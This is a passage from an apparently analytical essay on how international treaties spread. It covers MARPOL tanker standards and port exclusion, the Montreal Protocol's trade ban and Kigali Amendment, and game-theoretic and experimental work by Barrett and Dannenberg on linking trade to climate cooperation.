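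Shipowners want access to many ports. Tankers serve thousands of delivery points, and the National Academies describe ships of similar size as essentially interchangeable, so these ships compete for the same cargoes wherever they are. A ship that some ports refuse can compete for fewer cargoes and will probably resell for less. Port access matters less for a tanker that stays on one route.

Coastal countries can gain by refusing ships that may pollute their waters, and international law allows it. Ringbom (2023), in *Vessel-Source Pollution*, explains that ships have no general right to enter foreign ports, so a country can set conditions for entry. These conditions are easiest to justify legally when they concern a ship's design. A tanker without the required tanks is in violation while it is in port, where the country's authority is undisputed. If the country penalized the same tanker for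 dumping oil far away, it would be punishing something that happened outside its territory.

The choices of ports and shipowners can then reinforce each other. Suppose that SBT cost an owner $33,000 per voyage, as in the estimate above, and that the owner loses $50,000 whenever the best available cargo is bound for a port that refuses the ship. If ports with half of the trade refuse tankers without SBT, an owner without them loses an average of $25,000 per voyage, which is less than SBT cost. Once ports with more than about two thirds of the trade refuse such ships, SBT become the cheaper choice. If each lost cargo cost $100,000 instead, a third of the trade would be enough.

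Countries face a similar calculation. Suppose each tanker without SBT does $40,000 of damage to the coast of the country it visits. If hardly any tankers have SBT, the country must pay $100,000 extra to attract one that does, and this premium falls steadily to zero as the whole fleet installs them. Refusing tankers without SBT is then worthwhile once more than 60% of the fleet has them. With these invented numbers, there are two stable outcomes: either no port requires SBT and no owner installs them, or every port requires them and every owner has them. This is an indirect network effect like the one between cars and fuel stations in the previous section.

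MARPOL made the shift to segregated ballast tanks (SBT) easier by applying the strictest rules only to new ships. A country that refused every tanker without SBT in 1983 would have had trouble importing oil. It could refuse only the new ones with very little disruption to its imports, because plenty of older tankers could still deliver. Shipowners ordering new tankers therefore had reason to take the threat of refusal seriously even while most of the fleet had no SBT.

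### What happens to ships from countries that stay out

Article 5(4) of MARPOL prevents shipowners from escaping the standard by registering in a country outside the treaty. According to Ringbom, members must treat visiting ships the same way whether or not the ships' flag states have joined, a principle lawyers call "no more favorable treatment." A National Academies report on ship waste explains that because membership in a pollution treaty is a burden, countries would have a reason to stay out if non-members' ships could meet lower standards. Ports remove this advantage by holding all ships to the same standard.

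A country can require segregated ballast tanks on tankers that enter its ports, but not on those that merely pass through its waters. A tanker can therefore avoid members' inspectors by staying away from their ports. The Law of the Sea Convention, the 1982 treaty that sets out countries' rights at sea, also forbids countries to discriminate against ships of a particular country or to delay ships unduly.

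In the participation game, equal treatment removes the advantage of staying out but gives countries no great reward for joining. A tanker with SBT can enter members' ports even if its flag state has never signed MARPOL, and signing does nothing for a tanker without SBT. Once a country's shipowners have installed the equipment, joining requires little more of that country, so membership may follow the spread of the technology instead of causing it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's trade game, by contrast, a country gains from trade by joining the agreement itself.

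By June 2021, 160 countries with 99% of the world's tonnage had accepted MARPOL's rules on oil. Barrett's account predicts numbers like these, but they are not strong evidence for it, because countries accepted other parts of MARPOL almost as widely. Ringbom reports that 155 countries, also with 99% of tonnage, had accepted the annex on garbage, which countries can join separately. Garbage rules mostly concern what crews throw overboard, and the National Academies describe compliance with them as difficult to monitor. Something other than the ballast tank standard must therefore account for much of the participation. One possible explanation is equal treatment in ports, which applies throughout MARPOL. Another is that membership places little burden on a flag state that does not enforce the rules.

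A better test of tipping would be whether countries joined, and owners installed the equipment, faster once the major ports had acted. At least one later shipping treaty is a discouraging example. It requires ships to manage their ballast water so that they do not carry invasive species between seas. Wan (2016), in *Four routes to better maritime governance*, describes bringing it into force as a 27-year slog. Governments adopted the text in 2004, and it took effect only in 2017. By June 2021, however, its members had 91% of the world's tonnage. This is consistent with the start being the hard part, but it also shows that port control does not guarantee a quick start.

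Barrett's claims about tankers are more modest than the full tipping argument. In the 2008 article, Barrett says network effects "helped" to transform ocean shipping, but also credits MARPOL's success to standards that were "much easier to enforce". These are different mechanisms, because a rule could be easy to enforce even if it never became more attractive as others adopted it.

### American pressure, easy inspection and idle tankers

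American power is the most serious rival explanation for why governments agreed to require SBT. Mitchell says that they accepted the equipment rules largely to head off an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes a change of leadership from Britain to the United States. Britain had led the earlier efforts with moderate power and a fairly mild commitment. The United States cared much more, had far more influence over others, and could draw on more than 15 years of experience with failed policies.

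The United States could also act alone. In the mid-1970s its regulators were already drafting rules based on the 1973 treaty, with additional requirements on where the ballast tanks should go. It later required smaller crude oil tankers in its waters, those between 20,000 and 40,000 tons, to have SBT or crude oil washing, although MARPOL did not. Other governments could therefore expect that if they refused to agree on SBT, the world's tankers would still face American rules, which would be separate and perhaps stricter.

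This changes who does the tipping but doesn't refute the tipping argument. In the examples above, countries are all the same size and none wants to go first. But a country with a long coast and large oil imports may find it worthwhile to require SBT whatever the others do, and its ports may handle enough trade to persuade many owners to install them. In that case, no treaty is needed to get adoption started. American pressure explains less well why compliance was high in general. If only American ports had mattered, we would expect owners whose ships never went there to have left the tanks out. Few seem to have done so, which suggests that other ports, classification societies or the resale market mattered too.

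Mitchell's emphasis on inspection is the best-supported explanation of compliance, and it is partly compatible with Barrett's. Inspection lets a port identify which ships to refuse, and owners have more reason to order compliant ships if other ships could be detained in most of the world's ports rather than in one small port. However, if builders and classification societies would have insisted on SBT anyway, the number of ports would hardly matter. Mitchell's comparison cannot separate these explanations, because discharge limits had neither visible equipment to inspect nor the help of the shipyards.

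Inspection had its own weaknesses. In a 1989 study, the US Coast Guard found that its examinations of foreign ships' hull structure were "at best minimal". Inspectors spent between 11 and 36 hours on a hull, a small fraction of what a thorough examination would take, and left most of the work to flag states and classification societies. Those societies compete for shipowners' fees, and shipowners make up most of their boards. This system can reliably establish that a tanker has separate ballast tanks, but it is much less reliable at detecting corrosion in them.

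Another explanation is the state of the tanker market. When oil prices rose sharply in 1973, demand for tankers fell while shipyards were still delivering vessels ordered during the boom, and many ships lay idle. Since SBT take space away from cargo, a rule that forced existing tankers to install them would have reduced the surplus and raised earnings on the remaining capacity, which some owners may have welcomed. But MARPOL let existing tankers choose crude oil washing, which uses up no cargo space, so the rule did little to reduce the surplus. The surplus also can't explain why the same fleet obeyed the equipment standard but broke the discharge limits. It may have softened some owners' resistance during the negotiations, and it probably slowed the spread of SBT afterward, because owners with idle ships order fewer new ones.

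A change in procedure also helped. The 1969 amendments stalled because 32 governments had to actively accept them. Under MARPOL, an amendment to the technical rules binds every member that does not specifically object. This procedure is unrelated to ballast tanks, but it made later changes to tanker design much easier to bring into force.

### Double hulls

A double hull puts a second wall between the cargo and the sea, so a collision or grounding is less likely to release oil. In the 1970s, the United States failed to get other countries to require double hulls. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the United States acted without their agreement. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required double hulls on tankers ordered after June 1990 that would operate in American waters. Existing single-hull tankers had to stop operating there on a schedule that ended in 2010, or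 in 2015 if they had a double bottom or double sides.

The act's exceptions show how worried Congress was about turning tankers away. Until 2015, single-hulled ships could unload at a deepwater port, or transfer their oil to smaller vessels more than 60 miles from the coast. The United States bore the cost of its rule while it was ahead of other countries, but limited that cost by leaving some of the trade open to single-hulled ships.

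Other countries followed. The parties to MARPOL adopted their own double-hull standard, and the European Union sped up the timetable after the tankers *Erika* and *Prestige* sank off its Atlantic coast in 1999 and 2002. Marine Link's *MARPOL Redux* (2026), a trade press article, calls the American act the "star player" in the effort to deal with tanker disasters. Finland took the milder step of placing a large surcharge on crude oil that arrived in single-hulled ships.

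Double hulls fit Barrett's argument better than SBT in that adoption by some countries gave others more reason to adopt. When the United States and then Europe closed their ports to single-hulled tankers, those ships had to find work elsewhere. A country that still admitted them could expect more visits from the world's oldest and riskiest tankers, which gave it a reason to close its ports too. Shipyards also gained experience with the new design, and owners had fewer places to use the old one. But the order of events favors the explanation based on power. The United States, the most important player, acted without any assurance that others would follow, so it never faced a coordination game. The United States and Europe were also each responding to a disaster on their own coasts, and the benefit of preventing spills in one's own ports is largely local.

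Stena Bulk's *Oil spills, ITOPF, and why it matters that tankers are high standard* (2025), written by a shipping executive who chairs an industry body on spills, reports that spills have become over 90% less frequent since the 1970s, even though the oil trade has grown. Tanker design explains only part of this improvement. GlobalSpec's *Oil spills are less common than ever. Why?* argues that a full explanation must include both fewer severe accidents and less oil lost in each one. Double hulls can only reduce the amount of oil lost. The figures also leave out the oil that crews used to dump on purpose, which was the problem that segregated ballast tanks were meant to solve.

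### Tankers with other ports to go to

Excluding ships from ports works only if the ships need those ports, and some tankers that carry sanctioned oil do not. Since December 2022, Western governments have allowed their companies to ship or insure Russian oil only if it sells below a set price. A "shadow fleet" of tankers has grown in response, carrying oil from Russia and other sanctioned countries without Western services. Many of these ships are old, have owners who are hard to identify, and change flags often. By 2025 the European Union and Britain had each barred hundreds of them by name from their ports.

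This ban costs little to the owner of a tanker that carries Russian oil to China or India. In the earlier example, an owner lost $50,000 whenever the best cargo was bound for a closed port. An owner whose ship can fill its schedule with voyages between open ports loses nothing, however many other ports are closed. The loss therefore depends on the share of the trade open to that particular ship. A second network of ports, flags and insurers can make it stable for its members to stay outside the standard, even while everyone else complies. Sanctions may even strengthen this network by pushing ships into it and giving its insurers more customers.

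The shadow fleet has not escaped the SBT standard, however. China, India and Russia are all parties to MARPOL, and the dispute is over who may buy the oil, so inspectors in those countries can still turn away a ship with the wrong tanks. Most of the fleet also came from the ordinary market. A tanker that is 20 years old in 2026 was built in 2006, when double hulls were already standard for new ships, and removing the ballast tanks would save no money. The rival network has instead weakened the safeguards that need renewing, such as maintenance, honest surveys and insurance that will pay for a spill. An owner who leaves the mainstream market can stop paying for these immediately, but the tanks stay in the ship until it is scrapped.

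## The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members

Under MARPOL, a tanker with the right equipment can enter members' ports even if its own country never joined. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, bars members from trading with non-members in the chemicals it controls, so a country that stays out loses that trade. This makes the Protocol a closer match than MARPOL to Barrett and Dannenberg's trade game. But many countries had other strong reasons to join, and it is hard to tell how much of the treaty's success is due to the trade ban.

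### What CFCs do and what the treaty limits

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that do not burn. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. They are stable enough to survive the lower atmosphere and drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine starts a chain of reactions that destroys ozone, the gas that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), each 1% loss of ozone lets in 1 to 2% more of this radiation, enough to cause at least 100,000 extra cases of cataracts a year. CFCs do the same damage wherever they come from, so protecting the ozone layer is a public good.

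Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this theory in 1974, and the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols four years later. Other governments hesitated until British scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The 1987 Protocol required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1998, and later agreements required them to phase out CFCs completely by the end of 1995. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals had until 2010.

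The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tons of CFCs, imports none and exports 30 consumes 70. Because the treaty limits both production and consumption, a member cannot meet its obligations by closing its factories and importing CFCs instead.

### Article 4 step by step

Article 4 contains the rules on trade with non-members. For CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, members introduced them in stages:

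| Trade with non-members | Status |
|---|---|
| Imports of the chemicals | Banned from January 1990 |
| Exports of the chemicals | Banned from January 1993 |
| Imports of products that contain them | Banned by May 1993 |
| Imports of products made with them | Never banned |

The original version, in UNEP's *Article 4*, prohibited only developing-country members from exporting to non-members. Rich members could still export to them, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports from their consumption. If the country in the example above sold its 30 tons to a non-member, its consumption would count as 100 tons instead of 70, and it would have to use less at home to stay within its limit. The OECD explains that this gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join. In 1990 the members agreed to replace this rule with a ban on all exports to non-members.

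The ban on products covers six categories, including refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosols and insulation boards. Members never drew up similar lists for the chemicals they added later. By then the main producers had joined and the phase-out dates were close, so members decided that further lists were not worth the effort.

The negotiators had also planned to restrict imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which then ranged from electronics to frozen food. A panel of experts studied the idea in 1993. Laboratories could have detected traces of the chemicals in some goods, at great expense, but electronics cleaned with CFCs retained no traces. The protocol's members concluded in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban was not feasible "at this stage" and asked the panel to keep the question under review. Detection had also been a problem for limits on tanker discharges.

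Article 4 makes trade depend on a country's conduct as well as its formal membership. A non-member that shows it meets the treaty's limits can trade as if it had joined. A member that has not ratified a later amendment counts as a non-member for the chemicals that amendment added, so countries face a new participation game with each such amendment.

### How the ban makes staying out more expensive

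Suppose a country earns $100 million a year from exporting refrigerators that contain CFCs. If it joined the treaty, it would keep all its customers but spend an extra $60 million a year on substitutes. If members account for 30% of its export market, staying out costs it $30 million a year, so it stays out. Once they account for more than 60%, joining is cheaper. These numbers are invented and leave out the benefit to the ozone layer, but they show how each new member raises the cost of staying out for countries still outside the treaty.

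The ban also hurt non-members as buyers. From 1993, a non-member without its own CFC factories could buy CFCs only from other non-members, so it lost a supplier whenever a producing country joined the treaty.

The tipping point in this example depends on members' share of the market rather than their number. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed the Protocol in September 1987, but it could not take effect until countries with at least two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. They had done so by January 1989. A country whose customers were spread around the world in proportion to CFC use would have been past its 60% tipping point from the start. Because a few rich markets used most of the chemicals, the Protocol may have avoided the slow beginning that troubled the shipping treaties.

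### Why the threat was credible

Countries that refuse to trade usually hurt themselves as well, so outsiders may doubt their threats to do so. In the 2008 article, Barrett argues that the Montreal threat was credible because the ban protected members from leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to countries that have not accepted the restriction. Without a ban, factories in non-member countries could have made more CFC products and sold them to members' consumers. Members would then have paid for substitutes with little benefit to the ozone layer, and their manufacturers would have lost business to cheaper imports. Members therefore had reason to block these imports even if the ban persuaded nobody to join.

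Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. A country that missed its Kyoto target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. But the country had to impose this punishment on itself, and it could first insist on an easier target for the next period.

Leakage explains the import ban better than the export ban. Members that stop buying from outsiders protect their own manufacturers, but members that stop selling to outsiders lose customers, who may then build their own factories. This may be why rich countries banned imports from the beginning but at first left their own exports legal.

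Barrett's claim that the threat of trade restrictions was enough, so members never had to impose them, is true only in the sense that no major producer held out for long. The import ban took effect in January 1990, when India, China and many other countries had not yet joined. In 1997, by the OECD's count, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol but only 116 had ratified the 1990 amendment. The other 47 were therefore legally subject to a ban on trade in the chemicals the amendment had added, such as the solvent methyl chloroform. The threat did not move every government quickly, although many of the 47 probably traded so little in these chemicals that the ban barely affected them.

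### Exclusion and the market for substitutes

The trade ban works by exclusion, as export controls on AI chips do, but the growing market for substitutes is closer to a network effect. Each country that joined the treaty added customers for the substitutes, which gave companies more reason to develop them and produce them on a larger scale. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) describes a further step, in which a panel with close ties to industry regularly assesses what could replace each chemical. When the panel finds a good alternative, members can phase the chemical out, and companies that expect this have an incentive to look for the next alternative.

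Stephen Andersen, who worked on the problem at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), recalls in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* that companies' attitudes changed almost overnight. At a meeting on alternatives just before the signing in Montreal, corporate representatives had little to offer. Afterward, he says, they looked at what they had and found "much more than they expected themselves". The OECD cites American case studies in which many industries gave up CFCs faster or more cheaply than forecast.

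This evidence shows that regulation led companies to find substitutes, but not how much cheaper the substitutes became as more countries joined. The United States used a third of the world's CFCs in 1987, so American rules alone would have created a large market for substitutes. The cost reductions may be due more to a few big countries than to the dozens of small ones that joined later.

The old technology also became less useful as others abandoned it, because a refrigerator that runs on CFCs is hard to maintain once factories stop making CFCs. This pressure to switch did not come from Article 4, since it also affected countries that had already joined. In 1997 African countries proposed controls on exports of products such as used refrigerators because they feared these products would keep them dependent on outdated technology, but the members agreed only on recommendations.

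### Large benefits and willing manufacturers

For the United States, protecting the ozone layer was probably not a prisoners' dilemma. In 1988 the EPA estimated that the Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. These estimates extend far into the future and depend on how much a government is willing to pay to prevent a death, but even a tenth of the lower figure would have been several times the cost.

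A country in this position doesn't need the threat of lost trade to make it act. The ban does more to explain why countries with less to gain joined, and why rich members could make cuts without losing business to outsiders. Barrett recognizes this and calls the initial conditions "unusually favourable".

It also helped that the companies that made CFCs were well placed to make the replacements, so the treaty opened a new market for them as it closed the old one. DuPont, the leading American producer, no longer earned much from CFCs because its patents had run out. Some scholars therefore attribute the Protocol's success mainly to the chemical industry's support. On climate policy, Jessica Green, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, told Inside Climate News that the main obstacle is fossil fuel companies' political power, not free riding.

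Andersen's account is evidence against this, because it describes an industry that opposed the treaty until the day of the signing and thought it had blocked the deal. But DuPont had shifted earlier, announcing in October 1986 that it could have alternatives on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives. The incentives mattered because few customers would pay extra for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs. DuPont had an interest in rules that also bound its competitors, including those abroad, and a trade ban helped to provide them. Industry support and the treaty's design therefore seem to be more complementary than competing explanations.

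### Payments and later deadlines for developing countries

The original treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply but no dedicated fund to help with their costs. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of giving up the chemicals. By 2009 rich countries had contributed over $2.5 billion.

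Both concessions make the trade ban more effective by lowering the tipping point. In the refrigerator example, joining costs $60 million a year, so the country joins once members have 60% of its export market. If the Fund paid $40 million of this, 20% would be enough. If the country instead paid the full cost starting ten years from now, this would be equivalent, at an interest rate of 5%, to paying about $37 million a year starting now, so the tipping point would be about 37%.

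Barrett sees the payments and the ban as complements. The payments ensure that developing countries do not lose by joining, while the ban ensures that they lose by staying out. The payments also make the threat of a ban more legitimate, because it then enforces an arrangement that poorer countries can regard as fair. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of statistical research on environmental treaties, offers some support beyond the ozone case. It reports that countries are more likely to ratify treaties that offer financial or technical help.

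*Who will win the ozone game*, a game-theoretic analysis of the Protocol, identifies the ten-year delay for developing countries as a source of instability, and argues that these countries could have bargained harder over payments. The delay also allowed CFC production for developing countries to continue legally after rich countries had stopped using the chemicals. Smugglers could then pass off illegal shipments as permitted ones, for example as recycled CFCs. Article 4 did not prevent this, because it does not restrict trade between members. In 1997 the members agreed that each would have to license its imports and exports of the chemicals.

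### India and China

India and China are the best test of the ban, because both had large populations, used few CFCs per person and expected to use many more. Neither signed the treaty in 1987, but China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

Inside Climate News reports that India had planned to expand its production and use of CFCs. It changed its mind because it was losing potential markets, since members could not trade with it, and because it would receive payments if it joined the protocol.

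The timing does not show how much each of these reasons mattered. Neither country had joined by June 1990, when members created the Fund, but the import ban had been in force for only about six months, a short time to judge its effect. Both countries joined after the Fund was available and before the bans on exports and products took effect in 1993.

The size of the payments is more informative, because it suggests that rich countries did not want to rely on the threat of a trade ban alone. They set the Fund's first three-year budget at $160 million and added another $80 million to cover India and China. If they had been sure the ban would bring both countries in, they would have had little reason to increase the budget by half, except to make the deal look fair.

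They had good reason for caution. A small country that exports most of its refrigerators has a lot to lose from a trade ban. But China could expect to sell most of its refrigerators at home, and it could make its own CFCs. A trade ban is weakest against countries with large domestic markets, and here those were the countries whose future emissions mattered most.

### What the ratification dates show

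If joining the Protocol was a strategic complement, each country's joining should have led others to join sooner. Wagner (2016) tests this in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, using the dates on which countries ratified the Protocol. In Wagner's model, each government decides in every period whether to join. The net benefit of membership rises over time, and other countries' membership can either increase it, speeding up ratification, or reduce it, slowing ratification down. Wagner estimates which effect fits the actual dates better and simulates how the dates would have changed without particular links between countries.

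Bellelli and colleagues report the result as strong complementarity, which shortened the time to ratification by an average of 12%, or 208 days. These figures imply that countries took about 4.2 years on average to ratify instead of 4.7. Wagner considers three causes: trade and economic dependence, concern for reputation and links to other issues, and a sense of fairness. Trade seems to matter most, and trade relationships account for an 11% reduction in the time to ratification.

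This is the best statistical evidence that membership encouraged more membership, but it does not show that the treaty had a tipping point. A country that joined seven months sooner because others had joined might have joined eventually without them. Wagner's model also assumes that membership becomes more attractive over time, so it is better suited to measuring delays than to showing whether countries would have stayed out for good. The estimate also depends on how well the model separates countries' influence on one another from events around 1990 that affected them all, including new scientific findings and the creation of the Fund.

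Trade could also speed up ratification without any ban, for instance if governments want to please their trading partners. Bellelli and colleagues describe a comparison by Eric Neumayer (2002) of six treaties across 175 countries. A country's level of imports and exports was related to ratification of the three treaties that restrict trade, including the Montreal Protocol, but not significantly related to ratification of the other three, including the Kyoto Protocol. This suggests that the trade rules themselves mattered, although six treaties are too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

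By contrast, *Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) found little sign that countries were free riding or influencing one another when deciding whether to ratify the Montreal Protocol. It used a probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome such as ratification, and allowed each country's decision to depend on the decisions of others, including those with economic power over it.

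The limited free riding is consistent with almost every explanation of the treaty. Countries might have had little desire to free ride because the ban made it costly, the Fund paid their expenses, protection from skin cancer was worth the price, or the early obligations were easy to meet. Bellelli and colleagues point out that studies of participation generally struggle to measure whether a treaty demands more than its members would have done anyway.

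The finding of no influence between countries conflicts with Wagner's result, but it is weaker evidence. A yes-or-no outcome treats a country that joined in the first month the same as one that joined just before the cutoff, which discards the differences in timing that Wagner uses. It could easily miss a modest effect such as 208 days. *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024) extends the timing approach to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020, and allows countries to differ and to leave. Its simulations indicate that mechanisms which make membership more attractive as others join can lead to full membership sooner.

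### Illegal CFC-11 from inside the treaty

By 2009 every country in the world had joined the Protocol, so the original ban on trade with non-members no longer applied to any country. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, had risen by about 25%, or 13,000 tons, since 2012, even though countries had reported almost no production since 2006. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China.

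China had been a member for more than 25 years, and Article 4 does not apply between members. Like the secret cheater in the trade game, the manufacturers went unnoticed for several years, so full participation did not ensure compliance.

Scientists eventually detected the extra CFC-11 because the gas mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a few monitoring stations can measure the global total. Finding the source was harder, and was possible only because there were stations downwind of eastern China. Much of the world has no such coverage. After the discovery, China stepped up inspections and prosecutions, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise. They fell because of publicity and domestic enforcement rather than a trade ban.

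As of early 2026, compliance with the Protocol is close to 100%. Its members have eliminated almost all use of nearly 100 chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover fully by about 2066. Compliance figures rely mostly on countries' own reports, which also indicated high compliance during the illegal CFC-11 production. But even at its peak, that production was small compared with what the treaty had eliminated.

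### A new trade ban under the Kigali Amendment

Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009 Barrett proposed controlling them through the Montreal Protocol or a separate treaty modeled on it and predicted this would work. In 2016 the Protocol's members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which gradually reduces the production and consumption of HFCs.

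The Kigali Amendment is a harder test of the treaty's design because the benefit of cutting HFCs is a slightly cooler climate for the whole world. No country can expect the kind of return from acting alone that the United States could expect from cutting CFCs.

The current version of UNEP's *Article 4* bans trade in HFCs with countries that have not accepted the new limits. This ban is weaker than the one on CFCs because it does not begin until 2033 and covers only the chemicals themselves. It has no provision for a list of products that contain HFCs, so a country outside the amendment could still sell members air conditioners filled with them.

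Even so, 172 countries had ratified the amendment by January 2026, seven years before its fairly narrow trade ban begins. Some may have wanted to avoid the ban, which would matter most to companies that export HFCs. But countries also had other reasons to join. The Multilateral Fund helps developing countries with their costs, and in the United States, which joined in 2022, chemical companies with substitutes to sell lobbied for ratification. Since so many countries joined this early, payments and manufacturers' support probably account for more of the Montreal Protocol's success than the ban's reputation suggests. The countries still outside will be a better test of the ban as 2033 approaches.

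## Why countries can fail to coordinate even when all would gain

A country that loses trade because it stays out of a treaty can respond with trade barriers of its own. The chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol made up a small part of world trade, so they were hardly worth a trade war. A climate treaty that penalized all of an outsider's exports would be much more likely to provoke retaliation.

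William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, proposed a treaty of this kind in 2015 and called it a "climate club". Its members would adopt the same carbon price and put a tariff on imports from all other countries. In Nordhaus's simulations, every country, some countries or none joined the club, depending on the carbon price and the tariff. But Barrett and Dannenberg point out that Nordhaus assumed all countries had agreed in advance not to retaliate against the club. Once the club imposed its tariffs, an outsider would do better to break that agreement and retaliate. The trade game in the first section comes from Barrett and Dannenberg's model of what happens with and without retaliation.

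### Four possible games without retaliation

The model begins with trade between two countries. A country gets *a* if it alone imposes a tariff, *b* if neither does, *c* if both do, and *d* if only the other does, with a > b > c > d. Each country does better with a tariff whatever the other does, yet both prefer free trade to a tariff war. Pairs of countries can usually escape this prisoners' dilemma because each can retaliate with a tariff on the offender alone. But a country that punishes a free rider by withholding its own contribution to a public good hurts everybody.

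A linked agreement makes free trade conditional on supplying the public good. Members contribute to the good, trade freely with one another and put tariffs on outsiders. As in the first section, let α be what a country keeps by not contributing (5) and β the benefit that each contribution brings to every country (2). If k of the other N − 1 countries have joined and outsiders cannot retaliate, a country's gain from joining is

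(b − d)k + (a − b)(N − 1 − k) − (α − β)

The first term is what the country saves because the k members no longer tax its exports. The second is what it earns by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. The last is the free-riding gain it gives up.

The type of game depends on how the gain from free riding compares with (a − b)(N − 1), the amount a country earns from tariffs if it is the only member, and with (b − d)(N − 1), the amount it loses to tariffs if it is the only outsider. The table shows the four possibilities for five countries when free riding is worth 3.

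| Sole member's gain from tariffs | Sole outsider's loss from tariffs | Type of game | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (below 3) | 2 (below 3) | Prisoners' dilemma | Nobody |
| 5 (above 3) | 2 (below 3) | Chicken | Three countries |
| 2 (below 3) | 5 (above 3) | Coordination game | Everybody or nobody |
| 5 (above 3) | 5 (above 3) | Cooperation game | Everybody |

In the game of chicken, a country gains by joining while membership is small, but each new member has fewer outsiders left to tax, so the agreement stops growing at three members. In the cooperation game, joining is best whatever the others do. The coordination game in the third row has a tipping point of about 1.3 countries, which is less than half of the four others, so joining is the safer choice for a country that has no idea what the others will do.

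Nordhaus used a computer algorithm to find the outcome, which makes it hard to tell these games apart. When the algorithm finds a club that includes every country, the game might be a cooperation game, in which no country has any reason to hesitate, or a coordination game, in which the club could just as well have failed to form.

### Retaliation raises the tipping point

If outsiders can answer tariffs with tariffs, trade between a member and an outsider brings each of them only *c*. Joining then opens free trade with the k members but ends it with the N − 1 − k outsiders, and the gain from joining becomes

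(b − c)k − (b − c)(N − 1 − k) − (α − β)

This is zero at the tipping point:

k̂ = (N − 1)/2 + (α − β)/(2(b − c))

When half of the other countries have joined, a country that joins gains as many free-trade partners as it loses but still gives up α − β, so it stays out. Each further country that joins adds one partner inside the agreement and removes one outside it, which raises the net gain from joining by 2(b − c). Since α is larger than β and b is larger than c, the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries. A country that thinks each of the others is equally likely to join or stay out therefore does better by staying out, which makes "nobody joins" the risk-dominant outcome.

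Retaliation also rules out two of the four games, chicken and the cooperation game. Both require that a lone member gain, but under retaliation it never can, because it pays for the public good and loses free trade with everybody. The game is therefore a coordination game if (b − c)(N − 1) is greater than α − β, and a prisoners' dilemma if it is smaller.

In the first section's trade game, b was 3 and c was 0, so the tipping point is 2 + 3/6, or 2.5. Suppose that in the same game a tariff that met no retaliation would give 3.5 to the country imposing it and −1 to its target. A country would then gain by joining a single member if there were no retaliation, but would need three members if there were.

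If free trade with each partner is worth only 1, the tipping point rises to 2 + 3/2, or 3.5:

| How many of the other four join (b = 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from joining | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Payoff from staying out | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

Now only the last country to join gains anything, and it gains just 1. If one of the five members left, each of the remaining four would get 11 by staying and 12 by leaving. If free trade were worth less than 0.75 per partner, even the last country would stay out.

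The tipping point, as a share of the other countries, falls as the number of countries grows. With the payoffs in the table, it would be 88% with five countries and about 51% (101 of the 199 others) with 200. It stays above half however many countries there are.

A treaty that binds nobody until enough countries have signed removes the risk of moving first and spares early signers from retaliation while they wait. But the threshold has to be high enough. Barrett and Dannenberg set it at three of the five countries when b is 3. If the other two then stayed out against their own interest, each of the three members would get 12, compared with 17 if all five had kept free trade and contributed nothing. A threshold of four would guarantee members at least 17 but take longer to reach.

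### What 600 students did

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the model on 600 students at two German universities, in groups of five. They ran six versions of the experiment, with 20 groups in each. Players handed in a red card to contribute or a black card not to, and the instructions mentioned neither trade nor climate change. Each group first played five rounds of the ordinary public goods game, in which everyone received the gains from free trade regardless. The players then voted on whether to switch to the linked game for the next five rounds, and they voted three more times after that. They earned four cents per token.

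In some groups, a single vote could force everyone into the linked game, much as one country can impose tariffs without asking the others. When free trade was worth 3 per partner, 19 of the 20 groups tried the linked game, and 15 of those coordinated successfully. When it was worth 1, all 20 groups tried it, but fewer than half coordinated. Both versions have the same two equilibria, so standard theory does not predict a difference. The players evidently found it harder to trust one another when all five had to contribute.

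Failure reduced earnings and was hard to undo. In the first five linked rounds of the low-gain version, players earned an average of 10.8 tokens per round, down from 11.3 without linkage. Groups in the single-vote versions failed to coordinate on 18 occasions, and in 15 of them they either kept failing in the next phase or went back to the unlinked game.

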